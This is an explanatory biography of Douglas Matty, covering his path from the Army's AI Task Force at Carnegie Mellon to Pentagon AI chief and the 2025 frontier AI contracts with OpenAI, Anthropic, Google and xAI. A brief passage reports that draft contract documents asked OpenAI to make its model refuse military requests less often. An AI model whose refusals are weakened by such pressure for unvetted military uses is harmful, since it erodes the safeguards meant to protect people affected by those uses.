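# Douglas Matty: from the Army's AI Integration Center to Pentagon Chief Digital and AI Officer

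## Who Matty is, and his Army career before 2018

Douglas Matty is a retired US Army officer and engineer who worked on military artificial intelligence. Between 2018 and 2022 he helped set up, and then ran, the Army's AI organization at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. From April to December 2025 he headed the central data and AI office at the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since September 2025). He left for Golden Dome, the missile defense system that the Trump administration plans for the United States.

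Matty is notable mainly for two AI jobs. At the Army's AI Integration Center, he had to develop tools and train people within the Army. As the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Officer, he led the office responsible for getting AI into use across all the military services. During his tenure, the office signed contracts with the companies that develop the most capable general AI models, and then stopped reporting directly to the department's top leadership.

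| Dates | Post |
|---|---|
| Before 2018 | Army officer in air defense, then operations research, with staff posts in Iraq, on the Joint Staff and at Cyber Command |
| 2018 to September 2020 | Deputy director, Army AI Task Force |
| September 2020 to December 2022 | Director of the Task Force and founder of the AI Integration Center that grew out of it |
| Between December 2022 and April 2025 | Research director for AI and autonomy, University of Alabama in Huntsville; adjunct engineer at RAND, a research institute |
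| April to December 2025 | Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, Department of Defense |
| From December 2025 | Golden Dome |

The dates of Matty's Army AI posts come from MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet. The U.S. Army notice *Brig. Gen. Matt Easley Director, Cybersecurity, Army Chief Information Officer* (2020) supports the September 2020 date for Matty succeeding Matthew Easley as head of the Task Force, because it records Easley taking up a cybersecurity post that month. DefenseScoop, a defense news site, reports Matty's move to Golden Dome on its *Douglas Matty* page, which collects its coverage of him.

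Nearly everything public about Matty's career before 2018 comes from two accounts, both by people with reason to present him well. One is the Department of War's official biography, *Douglas “Doug” Matty*. The other is an internal email that Margie Palmieri, then the AI office's acting head, sent to senior officials on April 18, 2025 to announce his arrival. DefenseScoop's *Former Army AI leader tapped as Pentagon’s next CDAO* (2025) quotes the email at length. The two accounts agree in outline, but neither dates any of his early posts, so their order is partly uncertain.

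### The institutions around him

The Army created Army Futures Command in 2018 to run its modernization, which means working out what equipment and methods a future force will need and getting them developed. The Army placed its AI Task Force under this command the same year. The Joint AI Center (JAIC) was the Pentagon's first central AI office, called "joint" because it served all the military services.

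MeriTalk reported that the Army established its AI Task Force to support the JAIC, the Pentagon's central AI office, so the two had to work together from the start. The Potomac Officers Club profile *Matthew Easley* lists among Easley's duties as director aligning the Army's AI work with that of the other services and the JAIC. He also had to bring the latest advances from industry and universities into Army modernization. As Easley's deputy and then his successor, Matty therefore dealt with the JAIC from the Army's side years before he ran the organization that replaced it.

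That organization was the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO. (The same initials also stand for the officer at its head, the Pentagon's AI chief.) It combined four older bodies:

- the JAIC;
- the Defense Digital Service, a small team of software specialists;
- the Office of the Chief Data Officer, which set policy on how the department keeps and shares its data;
- Advana, a data analysis program that had grown up under the Comptroller, the department's chief financial official.

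In its own history, the CDAO traces the merger to 2021, when the four were still separate but had begun to collaborate. The Chief Data Officer and the JAIC started a joint effort to bring data and AI to the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces in a region or for a specific function. Advana and the Chief Data Officer worked together on cataloging data, and the Defense Digital Service reviewed both and made recommendations to them. Merging these bodies had a practical reason. A model that predicts vehicle breakdowns, for example, needs maintenance records that someone has collected, cleaned and made available, but in 2021 the people who handled the records and the people who built the models worked for different offices.

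The CDAO opened unofficially in January 2022 and became fully operational later that year. Its head was at first a principal staff assistant, reporting directly to the secretary or deputy secretary of defense, but the office lost that standing in August 2025, four months into Matty's term. The CDAO describes its purpose as speeding up the department's adoption of data, analytics and AI "from the boardroom to the battlefield". In practice, this covers software for the department's business functions and software for commanders and troops. The stated aim of both is "decision advantage", a military term for reaching good decisions sooner than an opponent.

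Matty was the third permanent chief of an office barely three years old. The first, Craig Martell, a commercial technology executive, started in April 2022 and resigned in early 2024. During his term the office took over the Global Information Dominance Experiments, a series of trials that US Northern Command had run. It also published a strategy for adopting data, analytics and AI, with a "hierarchy of needs" that put the things AI depends on, such as good data, ahead of AI itself. Radha Plumb, a specialist in defense acquisition (developing and buying equipment), succeeded him in April 2024. Under her, the office introduced Open DAGIR, a purchasing approach meant to let the department combine data tools from different vendors using common open standards. Plumb left in mid-January 2025, and Palmieri, the principal deputy, ran the office for the next three months.

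The department renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office on November 13, 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). In a September 2026 executive order, President Trump had told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Vincent (2026) pointed out in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the new wording marks no technical milestone and leaves existing AI regulations unchanged. Researchers normally reserve "artificial superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that would exceed human-level general intelligence. Cameron Stanley, who now oversees the office, said its existing programs and partnerships would continue without interruption.

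### Air defense and operations research

Matty earned a bachelor's degree in computer engineering at the US Military Academy at West Point and served about thirty years as a commissioned officer. His official biography does not give the year of his commission, but it mentions awards for service during the Cold War, so he was in uniform by 1991. It also mentions awards connected with Desert Shield and Desert Storm, the Gulf War operations of 1990 and 1991, but does not state that he served in the Gulf.

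Matty began in Air Defense Artillery, the branch of the Army that protects troops and fixed sites against aircraft and missiles. He returned to this field late in his career with Golden Dome. According to the Department of War, he held command and staff assignments in air defense and elsewhere, starting at the level of the battery, the artillery's equivalent of a company. A commander is responsible for a unit and what it does, while staff officers prepare the plans and analysis the commander uses to make decisions. Most of Matty's known later posts were staff posts.

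At some point he moved into Operations Research and Systems Analysis, one of the Army's functional areas, which are specialties that officers enter after their first years in a branch such as artillery or infantry. Operations research uses mathematics and data to support decisions. An analyst typically starts from a choice that a commander or official has to make, such as how to divide a fixed number of interceptor missiles among several bases. The analyst then models what each base is worth, how likely an attack on each one is, and how often an interceptor hits. The analyst compares the possible allocations and, just as important, checks how much the answer changes when the assumptions do, but the commander or official still makes the decision.

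Matty holds a master's degree in applied mathematics, with a minor in cryptography (the study of codes and secure communication), and another in national security studies from the US Army War College, the Army's school for senior officers. Palmieri's email also lists a period as an assistant professor of mathematical sciences, but not the name of the school.

### The MIT thesis

Matty earned a doctorate in engineering systems at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where his adviser was Deborah Nightingale. His doctoral work is the only part of these years documented in his own words. In *Stakeholder salience influence on bureaucratic program enterprise value creation*, Matty (2011) examined why attempts to reform defense acquisition keep failing.

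In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, had found that two-thirds of major weapons programs had to report budget overruns, and that they were running almost two years late. Matty noted that the president and the secretary of defense were both asking how to fix the acquisition system, and that experts had studied it almost continuously for more than forty years. He thought the usual remedy, traditional systems engineering, was part of the problem. This approach breaks a large problem into defined parts and controls how they fit together. In acquisition, it had not improved results and had produced a very complex bureaucracy that people had come to regard as inflexible and unreliable.

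He therefore concentrated on what he called policy resistance, the tendency of attempts to change a system to fail because the people inside it react to each one. He wanted to add "stakeholder salience" as a factor. Stakeholders are the parties with an interest in a program, such as the troops who will use a weapon, the contractor who builds it and the members of Congress who fund it. Their salience is the priority that managers give to their competing claims. Management theorists usually explain it by a party's power and the legitimacy and urgency of its claim.

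The key technical term in the thesis is "endogenous", which describes a factor that the system under study changes, as opposed to an exogenous one, which is fixed from outside. If a weapons program goes over budget, for example, auditors and congressional committees that had stayed in the background become the parties its manager must satisfy first. The manager's staff spend their time on reports and reviews, the engineering work slips, and the delay attracts more scrutiny. A reformer who adds another review makes this worse. An analyst who assigns each stakeholder a fixed weight at the outset will miss this loop, because it operates through changes in those weights. Matty wanted a framework in which the weights could change and those changes affected the value a program delivered.

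He built it using case studies and drew on engineering, management and the social sciences. He joined three widely used but largely unrelated frameworks by examining which elements influenced which. He described the result as an "intermediate level theory", more general than an account of particular programs but well short of a theory of all organizations, with some implications for policy. It proposes a way to understand failed reforms, not a tested remedy for them. Fourteen years later, as AI chief, he would buy technology through the same acquisition system.

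### Headquarters posts

Matty's remaining posts were in large headquarters. Palmieri listed him as an operations research analyst at Headquarters, Department of the Army, and separately as a member of the Office of the Deputy Under Secretary of the Army for Business Transformation. MeriTalk described a single job as an analyst in the business transformation office, and the two versions may well refer to the same assignment. In the Army, business transformation concerns administration, such as how the service manages money, staff and supplies, which is close to the subject of Matty's thesis.

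He also served on the staff of the commander of United States Forces–Iraq, the headquarters over all US troops in the country. That command existed only from January 2010 until the withdrawal in December 2011, so he served there within those two years, close to when he finished his doctorate. (MIT's catalog dates the thesis September 2010 and the degree February 2011.) His official biography also lists an award for Operation New Dawn, the last phase of the US military presence in Iraq, which began in September 2010.

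He worked in J8, the directorate for force structure, resources and assessment on the Joint Staff, which supports the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Its officers rely heavily on operations research to examine what forces and weapons the military needs and whether the budget will pay for them. The Department of War lists the Army headquarters and Joint Staff identification badges among his awards. Officers earn these badges by serving in those places, so they support two entries in Palmieri's list.

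The last headquarters in that list was US Cyber Command, which conducts military operations in computer networks. Palmieri gave only the name of the command. MeriTalk reported that Matty was a deputy director of its Capabilities Development Group, but not when he held the job or what he did there. Cyber Command was created in 2010 and the Army set up its AI Task Force in 2018, so he held the job at some point between those years.

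None of Matty's posts on record before 2018 had "artificial intelligence" in its title. He came to the field with training in computing and mathematics and long experience of how the Army and the Pentagon make decisions and spend money. He had also co-founded Project Healing Waters, a charity for veterans.

Matty was still in uniform when the Army's AI work began. Palmieri listed deputy director of the Task Force among the jobs Matty held as a commissioned officer. Matty's official biography places his later job as the Army's director of AI capabilities in the Senior Executive Service, the federal government's corps of top civilian managers. He evidently retired from active duty between the two jobs and continued working on the Army's AI program as a civilian.

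## Building the Army's AI center at Carnegie Mellon, 2018 to 2022

In August 2018, Lt. Gen. Bruce Crawford, the Army's chief information officer, told a conference that the service might form an AI task force in the next 90 days. AFCEA's *Army Considering Artificial Intelligence Task Force* reported that he tied the idea to the Joint AI Center, which the Pentagon was then creating. Army Secretary Mark Esper signed the directive creating the task force on October 2, according to the trade publication Inside Defense. Brig. Gen. Matthew Easley had already become director in September, according to Government Executive's *Brigadier General Matt Easley*.

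In slides for a keynote speech, Matty (2020) listed the tasks the directive had given the Task Force. It had to find the Army's existing projects in machine learning (software that learns patterns from examples instead of following rules written by hand) and work out how to extend them across the service. It also had to review policies that got in the way, set up a place to test AI, write a plan for recruiting and keeping skilled people, and support the Joint AI Center's projects. The list did not include inventing new kinds of AI. Gen. John Murray, the head of Army Futures Command, said in November 2018 that many of the AI tools exciting military leaders were new applications of things private citizens had used for a decade.

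### Why Carnegie Mellon

The Task Force put its main office in the National Robotics Engineering Center, a part of Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute about two miles from the main campus. Matty explained the choice in an interview for the Army's news service. *AI Task Force taking giant leaps forward* (Sheftick, 2019) reports that the Army already had ties to the university through its own research laboratory, and that the robotics center had worked for decades with NASA and with DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The building also held working robots, cameras and laser sensors that other sponsors had paid for.

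By late 2018, some leading technology companies, including Google, had refused to work directly with the military. Breaking Defense, a defense news site, suggested at the time that a university respected by civilian engineers could also make introductions that the Army could not. Easley told the site that he wanted to concentrate on a few universities instead of having "a little bit of money scattered" across many.

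The network still grew quickly. Nearly a dozen universities sent representatives to the activation ceremony on February 1, 2019, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Hosts Activation of U.S. Army AI Task Force* (2019). By October, nine had formal agreements with the Task Force. Five Carnegie Mellon employees ran an "AI Hub" that connected the Army with these partners, partly by translating between military and academic language.

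In March 2019, the Army's research laboratory signed a separate five-year, $72 million agreement with Carnegie Mellon. The university led a group of other universities in longer-term research on AI and autonomous systems. The money came from the laboratory, not the Task Force's budget, although the two organizations worked together.

### Easley, Matty and the title of founder

Easley worked near the Pentagon, where he could deal with senior officials, while his deputy ran the Pittsburgh office. In 2018 Breaking Defense described the deputy only as a colonel already working there; a year later Sheftick identified him as Matty. *Army leaders discuss benefits, challenges with AI systems* (Kimmons, 2019) reported that the whole organization had filled half of about 16 planned posts in March 2019. That October, the Pittsburgh office had five officers and two civilian employees.

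Shortly after becoming director in 2020, Matty described the move to Pittsburgh to Kersting in *Ep. 49* of a podcast by the Pittsburgh Technology Council, a local business association. He said Army leaders ordered the Washington staff to move there about a year after the Task Force began. The leaders visited in March 2020, liked what they saw and asked for a plan to expand. Matty said the organization "basically tripled our size" from 15 or 20 people, but he also said that approval had come only in late summer and that hiring was just beginning, so the increase was still mostly planned.

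Matty took the oath as director on August 28, 2020. MeriTalk dates the handover to September, which may only reflect the time between the ceremony and Easley's next post. Matty was still a colonel in October 2019 but took over as a senior civilian, so he left active duty in the ten months between. His new title, director of Army artificial intelligence capabilities, covered work across the service as well as the Pittsburgh office.

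The organization most likely changed its name in the summer of 2021. Matty still called it the Task Force in his slides of October 2020, as did Breaking Defense in May 2021, but by August 25, 2021, the Army Artificial Intelligence Integration Center (2021) was inviting research proposals under its new name. On October 13, an Army photographer's caption in *Army Advanced Technologies (Cloud and Data) Warriors Corner, AUSA Annual Meeting* (Loomis, 2021) still gave Matty's title as Task Force director.

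The Department of War calls Matty the founder of the AI Integration Center. This is accurate in the narrow sense that he was in charge when the organization expanded and took that name, and he had run its Pittsburgh office from close to the beginning. But the Center was an enlarged and renamed version of the Task Force, which Esper created and Easley led for its first two years. Many people in the Army treat the two as one organization, and FedTech (2025), a magazine on government technology, dates the Center's launch to 2019. If the two are one organization, Matty was one of several founders, and Easley has at least as good a claim to the title.

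### The first projects

The earliest pilot projects, in the spring of 2019, were modest. One used personnel data to flag possible risks so that officials could decide on security clearances sooner. Another searched images for military equipment such as tanks. By September 2019, Matty was describing four main "thrusts" in Fox News' *Warrior Maven Interview*: personnel, aircraft maintenance, long-range artillery and missiles, and the next generation of combat vehicles. He traced them to Esper's directive.

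The personnel project helped branch managers, who decide which officer goes to which post. Maj. Kevin Goulding, who had a master's degree from Carnegie Mellon, was writing an algorithm that would propose a complete set of assignments from data on officers' education and experience. This is harder than matching each officer to the best post. Suppose one officer scores 9 for a post in Korea and 8 for one in Texas, while a second scores 8 for Korea and 2 for Texas. Sending the first to Korea and the second to Texas gives a total of 11, but swapping them gives 16. With hundreds of officers and posts, nobody can compare all the combinations by hand. Goulding said he was "not making new math" and that the managers would keep their jobs.

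For maintenance, the Task Force worked on the H-60 Black Hawk helicopter. The Army had spent about 15 years putting sensors on vehicles and aircraft so that it could service them based on their condition instead of a fixed schedule. Matty wanted to use the data to predict faults further ahead, and eventually to do so for individual aircraft instead of the whole fleet. The forecasts also had to reach the supply system so that replacement parts would arrive in time. This project was the Task Force's main contribution to the Joint AI Center. The center was new and short of staff and procedures, so the Army led the helicopter maintenance work on its behalf.

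The artillery project began with an officer the Army had placed with a commercial satellite company for a year. The company photographed farmland, but its pictures also showed roads, buildings and equipment. The Task Force trained software to pick these out so that analysts would not have to look through every frame and commanders could find targets as far away as new missiles could reach. Col. Mark Orwat of the Joint AI Center said in 2019 that a machine needed 3.2 million pictures to learn what a person learns from one.

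Matty said on the podcast in 2020 that the Task Force had delivered working capability in all four areas in less than a year from spring 2019. He said some of it went into existing Army systems and some into new ones. He did not name the systems, and he gave no figures there or in his other interviews for faults predicted, money saved or assignments improved.

### Threat recognition, from problem to field trial

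The combat vehicle project involved two vehicles the Army was planning, one that could drive with or without a crew and another that was fully robotic. The Army wanted both vehicles to detect nearby threats and share what they detected, without giving soldiers more screens to watch.

The Task Force first worked on recognizing military vehicles in images. It then combined this software with the robotics center's existing hardware, including 360-degree cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. In September 2019, Matty expected a first integrated set of sensors in January 2020. The Army tried the system in the fall of 2020 at Project Convergence, its annual experiment in linking sensors, commanders and weapons. Park (2021), an officer at the Center, wrote in *Army’s Pittsburgh-based center accelerates development of AI applications* that one system had gone from concept to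 working equipment in 10 months, in time for that event. Park did not name the system, but the timing fits this one.

In Breaking Defense's *Project Convergence*, published in May 2021, Matty said the trial had shown that "having that person in the loop is not a huge time sink". This addressed a common worry that keeping humans in charge of weapons will be too slow against an enemy who does not. The vehicle sent only the detections that mattered, each with a level of confidence, rather than all its video, so the soldier had less to look at and could act sooner. Matty said this had accelerated the mission.

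For the 2021 experiment, his team added a stage in which the machines compared their results before any human saw them. If radar, a heat sensor and a camera all report a tank at the same place, it is less likely to be a decoy. A decoy that fools each sensor one time in ten would fool all three one time in a thousand if the sensors' errors were independent. But a well-made decoy is designed to fool several sensors at once, which makes that estimate less reliable. When the evidence was limited, the software could direct another sensor to look.

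The software also had to pick out what was worth a person's attention, so the team used a measure of surprise from information theory. A report of something with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits of information. That is one bit for an event as likely as a coin landing heads, and about ten for an event with one chance in a thousand. Breaking Defense used the term entropy, which strictly means the average of this quantity over all possible reports. A possible enemy patrol just behind headquarters would score high and could justify an alert even on weak evidence.

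Matty's claim about speed is plausible, but it rests on his own account of an experiment his organization took part in, and he gave no timings or error rates. It also overlooks that when software selects what to show, the soldier's control depends on how good that selection is. Matty talked about sparing soldiers false detections but not about real threats the software might filter out. He accepted that the machines would track far more than any human saw, but said this was already normal. He gave the example of a missile defense radar, which may discard slow, low-flying objects because its designers built it to look for ballistic missiles.

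The Task Force also worked with Carnegie Mellon and the contractor VISIMO so that each project would not have to start from nothing. They built a shared set of algorithms, test data and programming tools that Army units could use to develop their own AI. Lt. Col. Isaac Faber, the chief data scientist, said that without shared tools the Army's projects would "just be science experiments". The team had no code in August 2020 and a basic working version five months later, according to Breaking Defense's *Army Builds AI Development Toolkit For All Domain Ops*. About half a dozen organizations were evaluating it in 2021, and one test used Twitter posts about COVID-19.

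### Training soldiers and civilians

The best-documented results of Matty's time in Pittsburgh are the training programs. He thought that when the Pentagon paid companies to carry out its ideas, its own people never learned enough about the technology to see what else it could do. The Army therefore needed people who could build AI systems themselves, and leaders who understood what those people needed.

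| Program | Who took part | What they studied | Length and numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scholars | Officers and Army civilians | Graduate degree, mainly in data analysis or data engineering | About two years; 25 in the first class |
| AI Technicians | Soldiers | Certificate program, with cloud computing | 12 months; 16 graduates in the second class |
| Data Driven Leadership | Generals, senior civilians, then teams from major commands | Managing data and the policies AI depends on | Short course |
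| AI User | Soldiers and civilians who use data in their work | Using AI and data tools | Short course |

The first scholars, 20 officers and five civilians, began their master's degrees at Carnegie Mellon on August 31, 2020, according to *Artificial Intelligence Task Force Welcomes Inaugural Class of AI Scholars* (U.S. Army, 2020). The graduation ceremony on September 19, 2022, included all 25 scholars and the 16 technicians. *AFC recognizes Army AI Scholar and Technician Program graduates* (Chapman, 2022) reports that graduating soldiers then had to spend two to three years working on Army projects for the Center. Matty split the scholars into analysts, who develop the algorithms, and data engineers, who supply them with usable data, because he thought it unrealistic to expect one person to do both well.

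At a ceremony in April 2022, ten soldiers received the first official codes marking them as data analysts, data engineers or AI technicians, so that the Army could find them in its personnel system and assign them to suitable jobs (U.S. Army, *AUSA-Pittsburgh hosts Artificial Intelligence Symposium featuring AI2C, industry*, 2022). Civilians could take their skills back to their old employers. Blaine Perry, one of the first scholars, had been a flight test engineer at the Army's Redstone Test Center in Alabama and returned as its first chief data scientist (Barnett, *RTC engineer participates in artificial intelligence scholars program*, 2023).

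These numbers are small for an organization the size of the Army. Matty described the first class as a pilot and hoped to extend the program to other universities.

### What Matty said about AI

Matty's public statements in these years were mostly practical. In September 2019 he told Fox News that AI was "not just the algorithms", a point he often repeated. He used the phrase "AI stack" for all the parts that have to work together, including the sensors, computers, data, models, and the screens or machines that act on the results. A month later he told Sheftick that the stack should also include military doctrine, organization and training.

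On the 2020 podcast he said that AI mattered because computers could now learn from large amounts of data, and that Murray ranked it first among the technologies the Army needed. But he did not want to call it "the panacea". He thought people and data held it back more than algorithms did. He cited the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body set up by Congress, for the view that the workforce had the most room for improvement. He had started the leadership course with data management because AI could not spread through the Army without it. He also wanted faster development, in rounds of 60 to 90 days that ended with soldiers trying the product and criticizing it. He presented these trials as a way to make tools more useful, and did not say how the Army would establish that a tool was safe or reliable enough to use.

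Matty said very little about risk. His only remark on it in the October 2020 slides is that complex systems can behave in unexpected ways and that intelligent ones therefore increase "the opportunities and risks". The idea is close to his doctoral work on how large organizations respond to change, but he did not specify which risks he meant. The slides also list "Embed ethics for AI in land warfare" as a task, without details. He made his fullest comments on human control in May 2021, when discussing threat recognition.

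Matty spoke at the October 2021 conference about how the Army was drawing on America's robotics and AI communities, according to Hunter (2021), *AUSA 2021*, an Army photo caption that does not quote him. The ethical use of AI was one subject of the April 2022 symposium in Pittsburgh, but the Army quoted him there only on the value of continuing the discussion.

Easley had warned more directly in March 2019 that soldiers who wanted a clear answer might get one in which the system was only 80 percent confident, and that an enemy could plant false information to deceive it. He thought operators would need training to interpret such results, and that the Army might have to update its algorithms during combat. Others at the Task Force also worked on ethics, including Col. David Barnes, who taught philosophy at West Point and spent a period in Pittsburgh studying the subject. In April 2020, the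 Army said it had committed itself to the Pentagon's AI principles, which require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable (U.S. Army, 2020).

### The Center after Matty

Matty left in December 2022. Army leaders had praised the Center while he ran it, and Carnegie Mellon's president commended the training programs that June. On the 2020 podcast, Kersting had called the Task Force's progress "astounding". The Army and the university had a stake in the Center's success, and none of the praise came with an evaluation of whether the Center's tools helped the units that received them.

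The Center continued its work after Matty left. In March 2024 its soldiers flew drones and fixed software with a cavalry unit at an exercise in Germany. In April 2025 it was taking applications for its next class of technicians (U.S. Army, 2025). That August, Joseph Welch, a senior Futures Command official, said he wanted basic AI knowledge to reach every level of the Army, down to the rifle squad. FedTech, reporting on his speech, called the Center essential to that effort and said demand for AI skills in the Army far exceeded supply.

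On October 2, 2025, seven years to the day after Esper's directive, the Army closed Futures Command, merging it with the command responsible for training and doctrine to form the Transformation and Training Command, which also operates mostly from Austin. John Ferrari, a retired major general at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, had told Breaking Defense (*Army sunsets Futures Command, activates Transformation, Training Command*, 2025) that Futures Command never got the authority over buying equipment that its design assumed. He thought it would take a brave leader to admit that the command was not producing the expected results. He was criticizing the whole command and did not mention the AI Center.

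The Army has not made clear where the Center fits in the new command, and Breaking Defense did not mention the Center when it reported the merger. In December 2025 the Army created a permanent career field for officers who specialize in AI and machine learning. Much like the Scholars program, it includes graduate-level training and practical work building AI systems. The Army's announcement, *Army establishes new AI, machine learning career path for officers* (2025), mentions the Center only in the caption of a photograph from the 2024 exercise.

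## Appointment as Pentagon AI chief and the frontier AI contracts, 2023 to July 2025

Matty spent a little over two years outside government after leaving the Army's AI Center in December 2022. He was an adjunct executive engineer at RAND and led AI research at the University of Alabama in Huntsville. The Department of War lists his Huntsville title as director of research for AI and autonomy, while MeriTalk lists it as director of AI for contested logistics, which means keeping forces supplied while an enemy attacks the routes and networks they depend on. He may have held two posts, or the second title may describe part of the first job. Neither account mentions his specific research there.

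### Appointment and first testimony

In her email of Friday, April 18, 2025, Palmieri announced that Matty would take over as AI chief the following Monday. The office had lacked a permanent head for three months, and DefenseScoop reported that people had been asking about its future. Palmieri was pleased to have an appointed leader "so early in the administration" and expected this to help the Pentagon "accelerate and scale" its use of data, analytics and AI in line with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's priorities. In the passages DefenseScoop quoted, she set Matty no specific projects or deadlines.

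Edwards (2025) reported the appointment on May 7 in *Douglas Matty Named DOD Chief Digital & AI Officer*, just over two weeks after Matty started the job. The next day, Matty testified to a House Armed Services subcommittee alongside Katie Arrington, the acting chief information officer. According to a paraphrase of the session in Nimitz Tech (2025), a newsletter on congressional hearings, Matty said in his opening remarks that he would concentrate on common standards, computing infrastructure and hiring. He also called data and AI essential to readiness and deterrence.

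Representative Vindman asked how the Pentagon balanced the speed of AI with its obligations under the law of war. Matty described a framework of legal, ethical, technical and policy safeguards, and mentioned cooperation with other countries through a 16-nation AI council. He did not settle what a commander should do when a legal check takes longer than the time available.

Representative Crank asked how AI could work where an enemy had cut communications. Matty said the Pentagon was prioritizing "AI at echelon", meaning AI at every level of command, including systems that keep working in the field when they lose contact with headquarters. Such systems are harder to supervise because headquarters cannot correct them while they are out of contact. According to Nimitz Tech's summary, nobody on the subcommittee raised this problem.

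Matty said his office worked on contracting with the Defense Innovation Unit, which the Pentagon created to buy from commercial technology companies. The unit focused on speed, and the CDAO made sure systems could grow. Representative Khanna asked him about the administration's cuts to National Science Foundation grants for universities such as MIT. Matty neither defended nor opposed the cuts, but called for balanced investment across universities, federally funded research centers and industry.

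### The generative AI pilots he inherited

Before it signed the contracts of 2025, the Pentagon had been studying generative AI for almost two years. The technology produces text, images and other content on request. Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks set up Task Force Lima in August 2023 to work out where the department could use it. In December 2024, Plumb replaced the task force with the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, which was supposed to put the findings into practice quickly. Clark reported in *DOD's Chief AI Officer Launches Rapid Capability Cell, Frontier AI Pilots* that the cell would work on 15 uses of generative AI.

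The cell began with four pilot projects, two in warfighting and two in "enterprise management", the Pentagon's term for its own administration. The CDAO planned to run them with the Defense Innovation Unit and to try the tools in small steps with combatant commands. The full list of warfighting uses included operational planning, intelligence, weapons development and autonomous systems. The administrative uses included personnel and health care records, legal analysis and procurement.

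Plumb also planned "sandboxes", separate areas on government networks where staff could test AI without disturbing working systems. Troops would try frontier models at the Global Information Dominance Experiments and report problems to the developers. She set aside $40 million for small companies with generative AI products. She argued that the Pentagon had to bring commercial technology into its missions because American companies led the world in AI and China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were adopting it faster. Matty made much the same argument seven months later.

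### The four contracts

The CDAO signed the first large contract, with OpenAI, in mid-June 2025, about eight weeks after Matty started. The Pentagon wanted prototypes for warfighting and administration and expected the work to finish in July 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for ‘frontier AI’ projects*.

The contract was an other transaction agreement, which is exempt from many ordinary procurement rules. The Pentagon uses these agreements partly to attract companies that would otherwise avoid defense work, because the two sides can negotiate terms that a standard contract would fix in advance. If a company wins prototype work in a competition and completes it successfully, the Pentagon may give it a production contract without holding another competition. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company's agreement could lead to such a contract, which could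 be worth much more to OpenAI than the price of the prototype. These agreements bypass much of the acquisition system that Matty had studied at MIT without reforming it.

A CDAO official said OpenAI would prototype "agentic workflows", in which an AI model carries out a task over several steps, using software tools with limited human input. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* used vacation planning to distinguish generative models, which can suggest hotels, from agents, which can also book them. In a headquarters, an agent might check the stock of a spare part, find the nearest depot that has it and request it. The military had already tried agents for staff work. Its rules severely restricted projects that would let software use lethal force without human authorization, but did not ban them.

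The Pentagon and OpenAI described the purpose of the work differently. The official said that agentic workflows would increase "Joint Force lethality and enterprise efficiencies". OpenAI gave health care for service members, acquisition data and cyber defense as examples, and said its policies "prohibit its use for the development or use of weapons". Both descriptions could be accurate, since better planning software can make a force more lethal without being a weapon. But neither made clear how directly a company's model could support the use of weapons, and the Pentagon and Anthropic disputed a similar question in 2026.

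On July 14, the CDAO (2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI, each with the same $200 million ceiling as OpenAI's. Breaking Defense pointed out that total spending would reach $800 million only if the CDAO exercised every option, which it had not promised to do.

Accounts of the terms differ. The Pentagon called the OpenAI deal an other transaction agreement in June, but DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* described all four as indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity contracts, under which the buyer orders work as needed, up to a limit. Bowden (2025), in *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts*, reported that the contracts would last two years, although the Pentagon had expected OpenAI to finish in about one year. A defense official would not tell DefenseScoop whether the CDAO had ordered any work yet.

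Even the full $800 million would be less than 0.1 percent of the Pentagon's annual budget of roughly $1 trillion. The sum was also small for the companies. OpenAI had reported annualized revenue of $10 billion in June and had raised $40 billion in March. The contracts were probably worth more to the companies as a way into government business, and both OpenAI and xAI used their awards to launch divisions for government customers.

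### What the companies agreed to do

The CDAO published few details of the work. The Intercept published many more in September 2026 in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The news site had sued for the contract documents and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. All four companies had agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making".

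The companies had also agreed to advise the Pentagon. They would brief it on how well their models performed and where the technology was heading, forecast the risks of future models, comment on its AI strategy, and take part in tabletop exercises, which simulate a crisis or operation as a game. Google would also lead seminars on responsible AI and report on how adversaries used the technology. In return, the Pentagon could give the companies test data, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI.

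This exchange has a practical purpose because few people outside the companies know what their next models will be able to do. But a company that sells AI has an interest in recommending more of it. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, has criticized the growing role of industry leaders in buying, testing and overseeing technologies in which they have a financial stake.

Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that the companies' engineers were working "in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The contract language The Intercept quoted is less specific. It covers intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems, and the redactions make it hard to know how much of the work concerned targeting. In two of the documents, the Pentagon asked OpenAI to reduce how often its model refused military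 requests. The Pentagon and OpenAI said these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract had no such provision.

### Matty's case for commercial AI

In the July 14 announcement, Matty said that AI "is transforming the Department's ability to support our warfighters" and to keep its advantage over adversaries. He gave no example, and the new contracts were for prototypes, so they could not yet provide one. He treats falling behind a rival as the main danger, which is a good reason to adopt tools that work. But a force that rushes to adopt an unreliable tool could lose its advantage.

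He added that commercial products would speed up the use of AI in "Joint mission essential tasks", as well as in intelligence, business and information systems. The joint tasks are those that forces from several services must be able to do together to carry out a mission, and commanders use lists of them to plan training and judge readiness. Matty was therefore proposing to make AI part of ordinary military work, which would also make its failures more serious. He wanted to fit the commercial products into "an integrated capabilities approach", which resembles his argument in Pittsburgh that an algorithm is only one part of a working system.

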